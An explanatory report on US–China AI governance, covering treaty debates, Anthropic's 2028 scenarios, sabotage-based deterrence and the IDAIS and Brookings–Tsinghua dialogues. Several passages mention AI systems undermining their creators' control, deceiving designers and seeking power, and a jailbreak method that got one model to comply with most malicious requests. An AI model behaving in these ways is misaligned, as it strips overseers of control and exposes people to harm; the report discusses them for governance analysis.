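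Sacks is right that nothing stops a company from slowing down alone, but a rival might then overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people had to coordinate to survive it. But competitors who agree to hold back a product risk an antitrust case, so Sacks was inviting the companies to make an agreement while refusing them legal protection for it.

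Product liability is also a poor fit for the worst dangers. It works when a victim can sue and the company can pay. No company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that treaty supporters fear, and an American court would have little power over a developer in Hangzhou.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May while Trump was visiting Beijing, makes the case for staying ahead. Anthropic expects AI to be powerful enough by 2028 to change the balance of power between countries. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic fears that AI could do this work for them. The company therefore wants democracies to build the most capable systems first.

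The paper describes two versions of 2028. Washington acts in one and not in the other.

| | Washington tightens its policies | Washington does not |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in AI capability | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Chinese access to American chips | Much reduced | Continues through smuggling, licences and overseas data centres |
| World market | Mostly American AI | Cheap Chinese systems spread, especially in poorer countries |
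| Cybersecurity | Democracies repair their systems first | Chinese military hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure |
| Who shapes the rules | Democracies, with leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments |

The forecast depends mainly on computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

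Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect if the gap in chips is that large. Anthropic attributes this to two workarounds. The first is getting restricted chips by smuggling them or renting them in other countries. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The second is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

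Anthropic isn't a neutral source, since it loses business when a competitor copies Claude. The criminal charges are public, but nobody outside the companies can easily measure how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The forecast depends heavily on that share, because stopping distillation would open a much larger gap if Chinese engineers are mostly copying than if they are mostly inventing.

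Later events partly contradicted the paper. It said that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open models, but within three months Kimi K3, a Chinese model with weights that anyone could download, had reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anthropic could reply that Washington had not yet done what the company asked. The Commerce Department did not tighten its rules on overseas data centres until November.

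### Talking to Beijing from strength

Anthropic supports discussing safety with Chinese experts but thinks such talks go best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It expects a big lead to give the US leverage over China. It also argues that a close race puts pressure on companies to skip safety tests and makes governments hesitate to regulate.

Its position is that Chinese developers aren't careful enough to be trusted with the lead. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These are reasons to want Chinese companies to improve, but they don't show that a wide American lead would make Beijing more willing to negotiate.

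The history of arms control gives some reason to doubt that a country far behind its rival will agree to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969, when the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles, not earlier, when it was far behind. Kimmel's reading of China's nuclear build-up suggests the same pattern. A government that is behind may prefer to catch up before it accepts limits, because a freeze would make its weakness permanent.

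Anthropic also says little about what democracies should agree among themselves. Most of its recommendations are for Washington, such as enforcing export controls and promoting American AI abroad, and it assumes that a commanding lead will attract allies. But Kahn reports that the restriction on Fable 5 helped prompt the British government to study how losing access to American models would affect the country. Allies may hesitate to build their rules around a technology that Washington can withdraw.

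### Can a company want both a lead and a slowdown?

Four months after Anthropic urged the United States to pull further ahead, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. The two positions can be compatible, because a country that is 18 months ahead can spend some of that time on safety without falling behind. A two-month lead would be too short for that. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic hoped to secure a lead of about that length.

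Amodei's plan has democracies slow down before they coordinate with China. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the United States would have lost much of the lead that was supposed to persuade Beijing to negotiate by the time talks began. In May, Anthropic itself put that lead at only "at least several months".

Amodei's solution is to keep the export controls, so that China slows down as well. Anthropic's claims about distillation strengthen his case, because they support Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. The plan fails if Chinese developers can advance on their own.

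Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help it stay ahead. Sacks also distrusts Anthropic but wants to leave the industry largely to the market, whereas Karpf thinks an industry in an unregulated race is heading for the worst outcomes.

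Transformer's earlier article *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* made the opposite criticism, that Amodei warned of catastrophe and then proposed starting with transparency laws. His call for a slowdown partly answers that criticism. Anthropic's interests are a reason to check its claims about China carefully, but they don't determine whether those claims are true.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

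Anthropic wants a large and growing American lead, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think China would not tolerate one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect the two countries to end up in a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), similar to the nuclear one.

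Suppose Beijing learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, China may not survive, and if they keep control, the United States will have a power that China can't resist. Beijing is in mortal danger either way, so it would rather disable the project than wait. Washington would reason the same way about a Chinese project. Once both governments understand this, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance, because the other would wreck it.

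*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible forms of sabotage in order of escalation, from cyberattacks and tampering that corrupts a model to the destruction of data centres or the supply of chips. The paper lists precedents, including the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

Those precedents offer limited reassurance, because China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which neither Germany nor Iran had. The cyberattacks also failed to end Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States and Israel later bombed.

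Critics also doubt that both sides would know what would trigger an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, and a training run for a better coding assistant might look from outside like an attempt to build superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat only works if governments share certain beliefs. A president who thinks the dangers of superintelligence "won't happen" might not see why China would risk a war to stop an American project, so he might continue it and be surprised by the attack.

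Hidden projects also weaken deterrence, because a country can't sabotage a data centre it hasn't found. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed by a factor of three each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years and be easier to hide. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that this kind of deterrence is probably temporary. It also suggests that a long standoff might make misalignment more likely, at a time when each country needed AI that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals.

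Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated some of these objections. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack and how it might escalate. They also want governments to develop cyberattacks that could stop a project without missiles, and to build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They expect spies to find many of the projects and suggest inspections to make the standoff more stable.

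Their deeper reply is that the standoff doesn't depend on anyone adopting it as a policy. A state that feared for its survival would attack whether or not diplomats approved, so governments might as well prepare for it. In one of their scenarios, an American crash programme pulls ahead of China and Beijing treats it as a severe escalation, so Washington faces a crisis even though the programme never reaches superintelligence.

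This is a good argument against racing, and *Against racing to AGI* accepts that a race would raise the risk of escalation too. It is a weaker argument against a treaty, because clear thresholds and inspections are two of the main things a treaty would provide.

### How treaty supporters reply

Sacks's warning about China is an objection to rules that bind only the United States. Supporters of a treaty want the same limits on both countries, so their disagreement with him is about whether Beijing would accept and keep those limits. They also disagree with Trump about whether AI could escape its makers' control. If he is right that it won't, a halt would give up growth for much less benefit. Kratsios wants to keep AI rules local, but supporters can point to the OpenAI model that got into an Australian government service, since Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested the model.

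They reply to Anthropic that waiting for a stronger position could use up the time in which an agreement would help. Whether it would depends on how long the American lead is and whether export controls can extend it. If the lead is two years, democracies could settle their own rules before approaching Beijing, but they would hardly have time to draft them if it is closer to six months, as Scher and colleagues argue. Even a long lead would not protect against a misaligned system built in the United States.

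The argument with believers in deterrence is about whether one country can detect another's project in time. Sabotage and verification both depend on detection, so both work less well if large projects are easy to hide. A saboteur has the advantage of being able to act on a secret source, while a government that accuses a treaty partner of cheating may have to show its evidence. But inspectors could establish that a suspicious data centre was harmless before anyone attacked it. A treaty wouldn't remove the threat of force, since the MIRI draft allows members to disrupt a superintelligence project in a country that refuses to join.

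## The unofficial dialogues: who meets, how they work and what they have agreed

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes AI Safety in China, has counted twelve Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Of the eight that took place between 2022 and early 2024, only two focused on frontier AI safety, which covers the dangers an AI treaty would address. The table lists five of the main series.

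| Dialogue | Conveners | When | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security | Brookings and CISS, the security policy centre at Tsinghua University | Since October 2019 | Military AI, shared definitions, misuse by non-state actors |
| IDAIS | Four senior scientists, now with the Safe AI Forum | Since October 2023 | Extreme risks from frontier AI |
| China–US Track 1.5 | Chinese agencies and think tanks, with the Asia Society taking part | Since 2023 | Political trust, trade, AI and other technology |
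| China–Europe | CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Since 2024 | AI and international security |
| Digital economy | National Committee on US–China Relations and the China–US Green Fund | Eighth round in October 2025 | Chips, AI, wireless networks |

The five dialogues share some people and institutions. CISS hosts two of the series on the Chinese side. It held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has taken part in both the Brookings talks and IDAIS. If a government stopped listening to a few well-placed people, it could therefore lose several channels at once.

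Some contacts are less regular. In Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing*, two former American security officials describe "quiet preparatory work" on loss of control they did in Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit. They tried out possible frameworks for cooperation and looked for common ground.

### How a dialogue runs

A dialogue series usually starts with two institutions already in contact. In July 2019 Tsinghua held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum, and Brookings then asked Fu, who chaired CISS, about holding talks on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, gave this account in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among members of the dialogue.

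The Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest founded, helps to pay for the Brookings talks. Forrest himself spoke at the close of a round in Munich in 2025, and he has his own slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens". IDAIS began with four computer scientists: Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, now works with different partners to organise the meetings.

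Organisers want people who know the subject and still have access to officials. Colin Kahl, who led the American side of the Brookings talks in 2025, had run policy at the Pentagon under President Biden. A former head of AI testing for the US Air Force co-chaired one session in Munich, and Anthropic's Michael Sellitto chaired another, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). Xiao described a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, who don't all attend every round but meet among themselves between rounds.

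People who think talking to the other side is pointless are unlikely to spend several days doing it, so agreement among participants probably overstates agreement between the two countries. Some dialogues are also less unofficial than others. In one series on military AI, the experts on both sides have close government ties, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

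The conversations are normally off the record. When the Brookings talks began, the two teams agreed to keep them private, and they published nothing for a few years. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the talks, thinks this took pressure off the participants and built trust. He also gives some of the credit to dinners and side conversations, which had created personal relationships before the pandemic moved the meetings online.

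A former senior American official who took part in the military AI series told DefenseScoop that each of the private meetings probably included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official didn't mind, because the Americans wanted their points to reach Beijing and "it's faster if they write a report".

The dialogues produce different kinds of documents. IDAIS scientists discuss a subject for a day or more and then sign a joint statement. The digital economy group publishes a list of agreed recommendations. The Brookings and CISS teams built a glossary together, but they do much of their other work in parallel. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, say that the two sides published an interim report and that each side also issued three reports of its own on AI terms. A joint statement is easier to quote, but it contains only what everyone will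 sign, and two readers may understand the same sentence differently. Separate reports make those differences easier to see.

The results reach governments mainly through personal contacts. Before the military AI group met in Thailand in May 2024, its American members discussed their plans with Pentagon officials and were due to report back afterwards. One participant described visiting old colleagues to "basically debrief over a beer" and hoped the Chinese did the same. IDAIS is more formal. Its scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and to a group of policymakers in Venice.

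An official who hears a proposal through an unofficial dialogue can adopt it, change it or ignore it. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over what the talks produce. If an idea proves embarrassing, either government can point out that nobody in government proposed it.

### What the IDAIS scientists have signed

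The first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists 19 signatories, four of whom worked at institutions in China. The signatories warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades and that future systems might escape human control.

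The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. Companies would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If a system crossed a red line, every copy would have to be shut down immediately, which would hardly be possible for an open-weight model. The signatories did not say what the red lines should be.

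They did so in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, which the signatories described as a list they would add to:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** a system must not be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly agree to it and take part. This includes building a new system that is as capable or more so.
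- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- **Help with weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
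- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The rule on cyberattacks covers what a system is able to do, which a developer can test before release, but the rule on power seeking covers only what a system does, and people could argue at length about whether an increase in its influence was undue. The rule on self-improvement would let a company use AI to do most of the work on its next model, as long as people approved and helped. ControlAI and the AI Futures Project propose much stricter bans.

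The scientists wanted developers to have to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines, rather than regulators having to prove that they would. They also proposed that a country's access to world markets should depend on whether an international audit found its AI rules adequate. On the second day they presented these proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though they may only have been polite to the visiting Turing Award winners.

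At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the group worked on how governments might enforce such lines. One of the three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is for emergency preparedness agreements. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI disasters, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to early signs of danger. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced two years later would cover a small part of this.

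Another proposal, the Safety Assurance Framework, would require more of developers as their models became more dangerous. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model is getting close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the design was safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and a government could require experts to approve it before any further training. Developers would also have to monitor the model after release.

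The remaining proposal was for international funds to pay for independent research on safety and verification. The published texts differ on the size of these funds. In the version that Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. In the other version, they reach "a significant fraction". The difference is worth billions of dollars, and it suggests that the signatories found it easier to agree on creating the funds than on their size.

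Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Russell and others met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss deception. By then the scientists had test results to cite as well as predictions. They stated that some existing AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring, and called for global red lines that other countries could verify. They also wanted more work on systems that are safe by design, rather than reliance on protections added later. Of the five statements, this one deals most directly with loss of control.

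### From loss of control to hackers and terrorists

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused instead on criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research published the participants' statement in English and Chinese. They recommended that states "recognise the common threat" from the spread of these abilities and commit to preventing attacks. "Leading AI jurisdictions have a particular responsibility for coordination," they wrote, and they named the United States and China specifically.

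They expected non-state actors with very few resources to gain some of states' cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. Frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If that is right, AI had come close to the cyberattack red line, and may have crossed it, only two years after the scientists set it.

Most of the London measures are practical. Governments would strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and build their own capacity to test models. Developers would let trusted defenders use a new model early, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. To reduce the biological danger, companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders, and developers of open-weight models would try to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from their training data.

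The signatories also wanted to test models before deployment and delay the release of any that exceeded an agreed threshold of cyber capability. They said this rule should be "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", with governments and developers setting the thresholds together. The compact would be binding, but they didn't say whether it should be international. The rule concerns the release of models, and nothing in the statement would limit how powerful a model a company could train.

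IDAIS had addressed misuse before. The Ditchley Park signatories had worried about terrorists, and two of the five Beijing red lines concern weapons and cyberattacks. The London signatories still mentioned loss of control, but only briefly and as a later danger, which was a large change in emphasis from nine months earlier.

Better evidence probably explains much of the change, since by April 2026 people could see AI finding serious software flaws. The subject is also easier for two rivals to discuss, because a terrorist group is a common enemy and each government can act against it without admitting that its own companies might build something they can't control. The London statement is a better fit for the narrow agreements that Kimmel and others favour than for the halt that Scher and colleagues want.

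The Chinese and English texts also show how hard it is to agree on exact wording. In the English text, the signatories warn that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English text defines a non-state actor as a person or group outside government with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese text defines it as anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A hacker who secretly works for a state might count under one definition but not the other. Such differences do little harm in a scientists' statement, but they could cause a serious dispute in a treaty.

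### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The talks between Brookings and CISS began three years before ChatGPT was released, when the main worry was an arms race in military AI. Trust between the two countries was low, and they had few ways to talk about the subject. Meserole and his colleagues thought each side might misread what the other was building. They started with only two countries because they believed useful norms in nuclear policy had first emerged between the superpowers and then spread.

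The group had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS. It met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. Early discussions covered how AI weapons identify targets, what data trains them and whether they can comply with international law. In Munich in February 2025, nearly 40 people discussed how to sort AI risks by severity. They also compared more than 20 terms, including "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", and ran an exercise on AI in military command systems.

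Meserole thinks the most valuable step may have been an early exchange of memos, in which each side told the other before the meeting how it thought AI systems could fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand how unreliable these systems are, they will expect China to deploy them carelessly, and may cut corners themselves to keep up. A memo showing that the Chinese experts do understand the problem removes one argument for rushing, although the Chinese armed forces may not take those experts' advice.

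The glossary had a similar purpose. The teams published it in August 2024. Xiao mentions a precedent that encouraged them, the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after a decade of difficult talks. Dong Ting of CISS, who worked on the AI terms, says agreeing on definitions was only part of the aim. When the experts discussed "meaningful human control", they also tried to learn why the two countries understood it differently.

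The participants in the military AI series had the same difficulty. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's AI centre, recalled that the two sides were "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in print. For example, where the Americans wrote "system", the Chinese might write a word that translates as "platform".

Both series also use imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them for the Brookings talks, wrote scenarios in which either China or the United States could have had the accident, so participants could discuss a dangerous mistake without defending their own government. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider learned something about what each side feared from the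 scenarios it chose.

DefenseScoop describes an exercise from the military series in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot, though nobody meant to fire. The participants soon realised that in a tense situation nobody would believe it was an accident. According to the former senior official, the exercise was an "eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now saw that they needed details. The group then drafted standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents, so that a country could have some evidence that an accident was genuine.

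These conversations can be uncomfortable. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that weapons should be 75% safe. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, the official asked whether that meant "one dead American". The former senior official thought this might have been a joke.

By 2026 the Brookings talks had taken up the same subject as the London IDAIS meeting. In January Brookings published *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by members of both delegations. CISS discussed the subject with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue at separate meetings in Munich in February, and published its own report, *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors*, in March 2026. The report's six essays, by Lu, Xiao and colleagues, cover topics including how terrorists might use large language models, where the two countries see the risks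 differently, and what each could do at home. The last is about whether China and the United States can contain the danger at all.

The participants make fairly modest claims for their method. Edelman says the talks rest on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust, which the two governments lack. He thinks outsiders are useful mainly because they have time. Officials can't spend 100 hours in discussion or write a 50-page study of every question, so they need others to explore possible policies. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, says progress is "very jagged". Some rounds seem to achieve nothing, and then the group makes a lot of progress at once.

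Xiao believes the dialogue has met its original aims of building understanding and trust among the experts involved. She also admits that tension between the two governments limited what they could do, and that each round of sanctions made the next conversation harder. She still thinks experts should go ahead on subjects their governments are not ready to discuss. In January 2025 she could point to one such case, since the experts had agreed that humans should control nuclear launches before Biden and Xi endorsed the idea in Lima. That order of events does not show whether the experts' work influenced the presidents' statement.

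### Business people and serving officials

AI is only part of the agenda in other series. The National Committee on US–China Relations, a New York non-profit, and the China–US Green Fund bring together former officials, academics and people from industry to discuss the digital economy. At their eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, the Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor trade association.

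The group's recommendations appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Several are more specific than anything the two governments have accepted. The participants wanted both countries to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and to promote red lines for AI safety at the UN. They proposed a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control of AI, shielded from changes in relations between the two governments. They considered uniform safety standards too ambitious for now, and suggested testing methods that would let each country interpret the other's results.

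The same document also includes requests for looser controls on chips for civilian use, fewer visa refusals for Chinese researchers and joint projects for Chinese companies in the United States. Many of the participants' industries would benefit from these changes. An American official who supports export controls might distrust a text that combines these requests with safety proposals, though the combination doesn't make the safety proposals wrong.

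By contrast, serving Chinese officials took part in the Track 1.5 meeting with the Asia Society in August 2026. Officials who attend can hear the arguments directly rather than in a debrief, but they are likely to be more careful about what they say. The series had previously produced proposals on political, economic, technological and cultural cooperation, according to MLex, so AI has to share the agenda with many other subjects.

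### Choosing subjects that both sides can discuss

Organisers have to find topics that are useful but not dangerous to discuss. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on research on comparable events and their own experience to advise organisers in *International AI safety dialogues*. Fynn Heide went on to run the Safe AI Forum.

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) consider two ways a well-meant conversation could harm national security. It might help a rival build more powerful AI or reveal how capable a country's systems are. Even safety research can help a rival, because a technique such as training on human feedback makes a model more useful as well as easier to control.

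Guest and Williams therefore recommend subjects that participants can discuss without revealing technical secrets. These include lessons from regulation, how accidents might happen, possible red lines, and how outside auditors should examine a model. They also think some technical work is safe enough to discuss, such as ways to stop a system from seeking influence or to notice when it behaves strangely. Their list does not address ordinary spying, which a conference makes easier whatever its agenda.

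A topic that is safe to discuss is useful only if both sides are interested in it. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for shared interests in more than 40 documents from the two countries' governments and companies. The researchers read these in the original English and Chinese. To compare the two sides' concerns and proposals, they sorted the contents using an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that classifies each document by the risks and remedies it covers.

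The paper found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Documents from both countries showed concern about AI systems that are unreliable or hard to understand. Both sides also favoured involving many kinds of organisations in governance and saw a role for AI in improving safety. These are reasonable subjects for a first meeting, but they are far from a limit on frontier AI. The method also measures what governments and companies are willing to put in writing, which may differ from what they would give up. The paper also predates the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, so it does not reflect that change in American policy.

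Similar language can also hide a disagreement. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and participants in the digital economy dialogue warned that it does not exactly match what Americans mean by AI security. Researchers can compare documents to see whether both sides use the word, but they may have to ask the people who wrote them what they meant by it.

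## Do the unofficial dialogues change what governments do?

Unofficial talks reduce danger only if someone with power later acts differently because of them. This could happen in four main ways. Busy officials might adopt a proposal that experts have already worked out. Experts might correct a government's mistaken belief about what its rival fears, as Meserole hoped the early exchange of memos would do. Participants might later take government jobs and bring what they learned with them. And experts can keep meeting when a crisis stops the official talks.

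There is good evidence that experts keep meeting. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. But the Brookings–Tsinghua group kept meeting through the pandemic and two changes of president. However, neither government is known to have used the group to pass a message when official channels were closed.

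The evidence on careers is weaker. Kahl, Hass and Edelman worked in government before they joined the Brookings talks. Meserole, who helped start the talks, now runs the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up to work on safety. These moves give the group good contacts but don't show that it trains future officials.

It is harder to tell whether the talks changed what officials thought or proposed. Experts often recommend something that governments later do, but the governments might have done it anyway.

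### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best-known claim of influence concerns the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. In April 2024, shortly before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams had reached a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima that November, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

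People close to the talks vary in how confidently they link them to government decisions. Kahl told the Brookings audience in January 2025 that the group was proud the presidents had "endorsed this principle", but he did not quite claim that the group had caused this. Forrest, who helps pay for the talks, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". But the glossary appeared in August 2024, months after the experts had agreed on the principle. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, say the dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for Geneva. None of them names an official who took the idea from the group, or a document that passed it on.

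The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop", so Washington didn't need the idea from the dialogues. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with Beijing, and quoted an expert who thought "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree. The experts may even have got the idea from the government, since Kahl came to the talks from the Pentagon. If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, where the evidence is hardest to get.

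The claim that the group prepared the Geneva meeting is weaker. Hass, who takes part in the dialogue, called that meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in a Brookings podcast. Singer (2026) likewise says in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two sides came expecting different conversations. The experts had met nine times by then, so they were well placed to warn both governments about the mismatch. Either they didn't see it coming or the officials didn't act on what the experts told them.

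The experts may still have reassured each government that the other would accept the principle on nuclear weapons, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

### Hackers and terrorists on the summit agenda

The IDAIS scientists met in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 and urged states to cooperate against criminals and terrorists who use AI. Less than a month later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and Bessent promised talks on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The new models explain that promise better than the scientists' appeal does.

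At the end of March, a leak from Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos and its alleged "unprecedented cybersecurity risks", according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026). Geopolitechs' transcript of the television interview where Bessent promised the talks shows that he called Mythos a "step function jump" in power shortly before he turned to non-state actors. He didn't mention the scientists. MacCarthy and Schonander also call Mythos "apparently a gamechanger" for the administration. AI Safety in China reports that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a major Beijing foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos in an essay about shared dangers on the day Trump arrived.

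The London group also had very little time to influence the summit agenda. Within nine days of the end of the London meeting, while Kelly and Beall were in China (22 to 28 April), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had a standing effort to monitor AI risks and that AI would be on the agenda. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research posted the London statement on 27 May, after the summit, though the participants may have shared it with officials earlier.

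The governments' agenda was also broader than the London scientists' statement, which contained no proposals about autonomous weapons. According to Fudan University, which relayed the *Journal*'s reporting, the topics under consideration were attacks by non-state actors, failures or loss of control of frontier models, and autonomous weapons.

Mythos probably explains both the statement and the agenda. The scientists were reacting to the same hacking abilities that worried Bessent.

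The Brookings–Tsinghua group has a better claim to have influenced governments on this subject, because it published its report on non-state actors in January, before the public had heard of Mythos. When Mythos made the problem urgent, officials could have drawn on an analysis that experts from both countries had already written. Edelman thinks unofficial talks should work this way, but no official has said they used the report.

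### Red lines in law and company policy

In March 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed five red lines in Beijing. Two years later, the London scientists were still asking for binding rules. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had a national law forbidding companies to build systems that could cross the red lines.

Some American states have taken partial steps. A 2025 California law, for example, covers several of the dangers the scientists raised, including help with weapons of mass destruction and models that evade their developers' control. It requires large developers to publish how they assess them and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't prohibit any capability. American legislators had plenty of other sources for those concerns, so the overlap is weak evidence that the scientists influenced them.

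Company policies are also hard to credit to the dialogues, because some of them came first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both called for stronger safeguards as models gained dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with weapons, and both were public before the scientists met in Beijing. In May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks. That was two months after the Beijing statement, but governments had organised the summit, and each company could choose its own thresholds.

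The closest match to a proposal from the dialogues is a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, a combination similar to one the IDAIS scientists had proposed in Venice the year before. Singer reports that the laboratory has also developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. The people involved belong to a small community, so some influence is likely. But a laboratory's framework doesn't bind Chinese companies. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year.

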